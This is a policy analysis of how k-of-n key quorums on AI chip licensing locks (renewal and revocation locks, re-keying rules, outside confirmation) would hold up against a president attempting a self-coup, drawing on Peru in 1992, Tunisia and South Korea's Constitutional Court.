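With twelve keys, six captured holders and three absent ones, the quorum k can be seven, eight or nine. If six holders might be absent instead of three, no quorum works, because k would have to be at least seven and at most six. A quorum can work only if the captured and absent holders together number fewer than the keys.

The two numbers apply in different circumstances. In an ordinary year, holders who fall ill or lose their devices count toward a, and even holders loyal to the president would sign a lawful renewal. During a self-coup, absence doesn't weaken a renewal lock. If a renewal needs seven signatures and the president has captured six, arresting the other six holders doesn't help the president unless one of them gives in.

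A revocation lock has to work even when some holders are captured and others are absent at the same time. Neither group will sign a stop order, so at most n − c − a holders can, which is three of twelve in the example. A stop quorum of three would work against the president, but it would also let any three malicious or frightened holders switch off the country's large computers at any time.

Restarting the chips without the president's help is even harder. The free holders would have to supply k signatures, and k would have to be greater than c, so n must be greater than 2c + a. With six captured holders and three absent, that means at least sixteen keys and a quorum of seven. With twelve keys and three absent holders, the lock could tolerate four captured holders, and the remaining five could restart the chips. This condition would matter to a legislature that wanted to use the computers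 itself while resisting a self-coup. Most countries would probably settle for stopping the president and restarting the chips later.

Between seven and nine, a higher quorum protects better against capture but is easier to block. With a quorum of seven, six holders would have to refuse before the chips stopped, while with nine only four would. A higher quorum is also more vulnerable to lost keys. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance each year of losing a key, as in the earlier example of the trustees, and nobody can replace it. Over five years, Petrie's figure for a chip's working life, the chance that too few keys remain is about 3% with a quorum of seven, 11% with eight and 28% with nine. In a design with fixed keys, those chips would be permanently unusable, so the high quorum that seems best against a president could easily do more damage than most presidents would.

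The quorum should also stay the same when holders disappear, at least for renewals. If the rule were a majority of the remaining holders, a president who had captured six of twelve would be one signature short. But if the president dissolved an uncaptured body with three keys, nine holders would remain, a majority would be five, and the six captured holders would be enough.

Stop orders have the opposite problem, as South Korea's Constitutional Court shows. Removing a president takes the votes of six of its nine justices, so four can normally block a removal. A post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect points out that three were enough during the crisis because the court had a vacancy. Since the threshold stayed at six, the empty seat helped the president as much as a vote against removal. Another I-CONnect post, from a symposium on the martial law declaration, describes how appointments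 to the court became critical to the impeachment trial. The vacancy did not change the result, because the justices who ruled in April 2025 were unanimous. Lowering the stop quorum when holders fail to answer test messages would avoid the problem, but a hostile group could then lower it by cutting off other holders.

The number of absent holders is easy to measure, because a year of practice renewals would show how many fail to answer on a bad day. Drills cannot measure c, because holders know that the threats in an exercise are not real. The best available evidence is the record of past self-coups, although the people those presidents dealt with had no keys.

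### When holders fail together

The formula assumes that each holder is lost independently, but in a self-coup, one decree or police operation can capture or silence a whole group. Suppose there are twelve keys and each has a 30% chance of loss, so 3.6 are lost on average. To win, the president must capture seven signatures under a renewal lock with a quorum of seven, or silence seven holders under a revocation lock with a quorum of six.

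| How the keys fail | Chance of losing 7 or more | Chance of losing 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 3.9% | 51% |
| In four groups of three | 8.4% | 35% |
| All together | 30% | 30% |

The four groups might be legislators, state governors, foreign officials and citizens, with three keys each. If the same thing always happens to all three holders in a group, the president needs three of the four groups, and the chance of success more than doubles compared with independent holders. If one event can remove all twelve holders, the lock is no better than one with a single key. Twelve legislators from the same parliament are close to this case, because one decree dissolving parliament removes them all, unless the keys belong to them personally and not to their office.

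In the last column, where the president needs only four keys, spreading them among independent holders makes the president more likely to succeed, because the average number captured is already close to four. Diversity helps only if the quorum is well above the number of keys the designers expect to lose. A country that expects a president to capture a third of its holders therefore cannot make up for a low quorum by choosing more diverse holders.

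It is also easy to overestimate how independent the key holders are. Three governors from different parties may use the same model of signing device, and a forced software update could disable all three. Foreign and domestic holders may both depend on one satellite company. It would help to list each event that could remove keys, such as a search warrant, a border closure, a recall of one manufacturer's devices or a new emergency law, and count how many keys it affects. If any one event would remove seven of the twelve keys, the designers should move some of those keys before estimating how likely the other events are.

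### When the president replaces the holders

A president who dissolves a legislature stops it from signing, but can then hold an election for a new one. If the key belongs to the institution, the president's supporters gain control of it by winning that election. Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992, and 231 days later voters elected a constituent congress with a majority for his supporters. If permission had needed weekly renewal, the old Congress would have left 33 renewals in a row unsigned, and the new one would have signed the next. In Tunisia, any parliament elected under Saied's 2022 constitution would likewise have inherited the old parliament's key.

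In the twelve-key example, if the president has captured six holders, the quorum is eight, and the dissolved legislature's three keys are unused, the president is two signatures short. If an election then produces a friendly legislature, the president has nine signatures, which is enough for any of the quorums that worked before. Replacing the legislature does less harm to a revocation lock, because the dissolved legislature had already stopped signing stop orders.

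Peru's voters did choose that congress, in an election that foreign governments had demanded. So it isn't obvious that the new members should have had no claim to the key, and the dispute is over who decides. There are several ways to attach a key to its holder:

| The key belongs to | After the president dissolves the body | After the president's allies win a new election | After an ordinary election |
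|---|---|---|---|
| Named people | They can still refuse, and can sign stop orders if free | No change | Defeated members keep their keys |
| An office | Nobody renews and nobody signs a stop order | The allies can sign renewals | Winners take over at once |
| An office, with outside confirmation | Nobody renews and nobody signs a stop order | The allies can sign if the outsiders accept the election | Winners take over after a delay |

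Keys tied to named people protect against a takeover longest, but the arrangement gets worse with time. Members retire, die or lose their devices, as a trustee of the cryptographers' association did in 2025. After ten years, politicians whom voters have rejected twice might still have power over a country's computers. Former members also risk less by selling their signatures, since they have no seat to lose.

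Outside confirmation is meant to combine an institution's continuity with some protection against a fake successor. Other keyholders, a group of foreign courts or an international body would have to approve the new members before the chips accepted their keys. In Peru, the Organization of American States would have been an obvious candidate, but its members had pressed Fujimori for the election and would have found it very awkward to reject the winners. Confirmation would probably have delayed his control of the key by only a few weeks. Confirmers would also face the same recognition problem as foreign keyholders. They would do better with a narrow question agreed in advance, such as whether every dismissed legislator was free to stand for election and campaign. Even then, they might argue for months before reaching an honest answer, and a genuinely elected legislature would have no key in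 the meantime.

### Who may change the list of keys

All of these arrangements depend on who controls re-keying. Petrie proposes fixed keys, which nobody could change on existing chips. He prefers them partly because a list written after manufacture could be wrong by accident or on purpose. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only some of them. With regular elections, each year's legislators would control the chips made that year. A president who won over the current legislature would control the newest chips but would still need former members to run the older ones.

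With fixed keys, a president's simplest legal route is to buy new chips with a friendlier list of key holders. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development. That includes one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful. Changing a list of keys is a smaller job than adding a new processor, so the first stage could be shorter. A president who wanted only enough computing power for surveillance would not have to replace every chip. Still, the delay would probably last years, and legislators and courts can sometimes recover in that time.

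FlexHEG would let k of n authorised parties approve an update, including one that changes who approves the next. Petrie and Aarne also suggest different quorums for different changes, such as a supermajority for the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within set limits. This lets holders replace a colleague who has died or a government that has collapsed, but a president could exploit it if changing the list of holders takes fewer signatures than renewing a licence. If renewals need eight of twelve signatures and list changes need seven, a president who controls seven holders cannot renew a licence directly. Those seven can instead approve a new list made up entirely of loyalists, who then sign the renewal. Changing the list should therefore be at least as hard as renewing a licence.

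A slower version of the attack exploits the replacement of individual holders. Suppose one of the twelve dies, and the rule lets a majority of the other eleven choose a successor. The president's six captured holders are a majority of eleven, so they choose a seventh ally. If the quorum is seven, the president's allies can now meet it without having done anything that looks like an attack. A fixed threshold for replacements would prevent this, but it would leave a seat empty when the holders disagree, which under a renewal lock slightly raises the risk of an accidental shutdown.

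Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence could name the oldest version of the rules that a chip may run. Owners could then delay a new rule only until their current licence runs out, instead of never installing it. But whoever signs licences could also force every chip to install the latest approved update, even one that changes the keys. A waiting period would give the other holders a chance to react. For example, a new list of keys might take effect only ninety days after its approval, and any four of the old holders might be able to cancel it before then. Four holders could also block a lawful change this way, so the cancellation should perhaps expire after a second vote.

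A captured holder could also secretly approve a renewal or a new list while telling everyone else that they had refused. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves it was made, but proving that someone has not signed would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key. They suggest keeping each private key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs, so that it could not approve two conflicting updates. A holder could then show colleagues a numbered record with no gaps. The president could use the same record to find out exactly who had refused, so a frightened holder might prefer to leave no record at all.

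Two exercises would help settle these questions before a crisis. In one, a team would receive an executive's legal powers, including search warrants, emergency orders and control of the agency that buys chips, and would try to make a test chip accept a new key. The manufacturer's real engineers and lawyers should take part, because the most likely weak point is the company complying with an official-looking order. If the team succeeded with a single letter to the manufacturer, having more keyholders would add little protection.

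In the other exercise, the outside confirmers would receive files on several new legislatures with the countries' names removed. Some would describe ordinary transfers of power. One would describe Peru in November 1992, which had foreign observers, a real vote and a president who had used tanks to close the previous congress. The organisers would record how long the confirmers took and whether they agreed. If they approved the Peruvian file, outside confirmation would delay a president who holds elections but would not stop that president from getting the key.
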